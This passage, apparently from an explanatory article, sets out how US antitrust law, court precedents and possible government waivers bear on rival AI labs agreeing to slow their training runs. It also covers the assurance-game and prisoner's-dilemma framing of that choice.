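The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid them from independently doing the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, since similar behaviour alone is not enough. The leaders gave no speed, date or limit in their posts, so it is harder to see what they agreed on. A detailed pact to delay training runs would be much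 easier to challenge in court.

Such a pact might be illegal even if the labs meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. A lab that said competition leads to unsafe AI would be making a similar argument.

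Under antitrust law, courts usually weigh the benefits of sharing information against the harm to competition, so labs can probably share test methods, incident reports and safety research with little legal risk. Joint research ventures and standards bodies can also notify the government to limit the damages they would owe if they lost a lawsuit. Discussing plans for future products is much riskier, because competitors who know each other's plans can easily coordinate. But a lab that wants to know whether its rivals will hold back has to ask about those plans.

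The legal risk could even turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each lab and racing alone is worth 3. If an agreement to hold back exposed each lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of more than 1, mutual restraint would be worth less than racing alone.

Labs can reduce this antitrust risk by making separate public promises and letting an evaluator report on each. Lawyers could still argue that the promises amounted to an agreement, especially if each lab's promise applied only while the others kept theirs. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing.

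The government could do more. In September Amodei asked it to mediate talks between labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would have precedents. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act has given companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow voluntary agreements that the government has approved. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A law that set the same limits for every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

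Altman thought labs didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption, which might take a long time. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together outside antitrust law, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

The meeting of 3 December brought rival labs together with officials, which is close to the mediation Amodei had asked for. But the presence of officials doesn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had broken the Sherman Act by propping up prices, even though the companies said government officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it.
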